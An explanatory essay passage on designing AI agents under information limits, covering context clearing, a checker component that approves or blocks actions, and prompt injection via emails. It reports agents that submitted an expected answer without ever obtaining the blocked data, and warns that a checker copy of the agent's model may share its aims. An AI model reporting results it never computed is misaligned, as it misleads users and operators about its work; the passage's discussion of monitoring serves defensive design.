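Agents may fail more often when they can't see earlier error messages. Zhang and colleagues normally kept these messages when they removed old results from the context. When they removed the errors too, the share of failed attempts to open a page rose from 18.6% to 22.6% for one small model and from 20.4% to 24.6% for another. They also warn that clearing the context could remove safety warnings, although they didn't test this.

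An agent that lacks the information it needs may also answer anyway instead of reporting the gap. One of the impossible tasks in *Permission Denied* was to count the tokens in a dataset on a website that the policy blocked. In 13 runs, agents submitted the expected number, 79586, and passed. Davidovich and colleagues describe a run in which the download failed and the agent never did the count. They think the model may have memorized the answer, but can't confirm it. A user who received only the number couldn't have known that the agent had never seen the data. An operator could catch this by checking the tool logs to see whether the agent obtained the data its answer depends on.

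### A separate checker

One reply is that another component can check for warnings on the agent's behalf. The assistant would propose a meeting at four, and a checker with access to Dana's full calendar would approve or block it. The checker has to see both the proposed action and the relevant data. It also has to act before the action takes effect, though checking afterward may be enough for a meeting, unlike a payment.

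The checker's reply must also be narrow. "Blocked because Dana will be sedated" would give the assistant the information the interface withheld. Even "blocked" alone reveals something, so these replies must count toward the same limit as answers to other questions. If someone needs the reason, the checker could send it to Dana, who already knows it, and let her decide.

Instructions planted in emails and calendar notes can also mislead a checker that reads them. Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code avoids most of this risk by not reading tool results, but this also means it couldn't detect a misspelled address in an invoice email. An operator can limit the damage by giving the checker no tools and letting it reply only "approve", "block" or "ask a person". A misled checker could still approve a fraudulent payment, so large payments would need another safeguard too.

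The information withheld from the agent has moved to another component, the checker. *Entanglement* makes the same argument about the chess program. The move is an improvement if the checker is simple software or a model that the operator has more reason to trust. If the checker is another copy of the agent's model, it protects the operator against careless disclosure by the agent, but much less against a model that works against its operator, because the copy with the full view may have the same aims.
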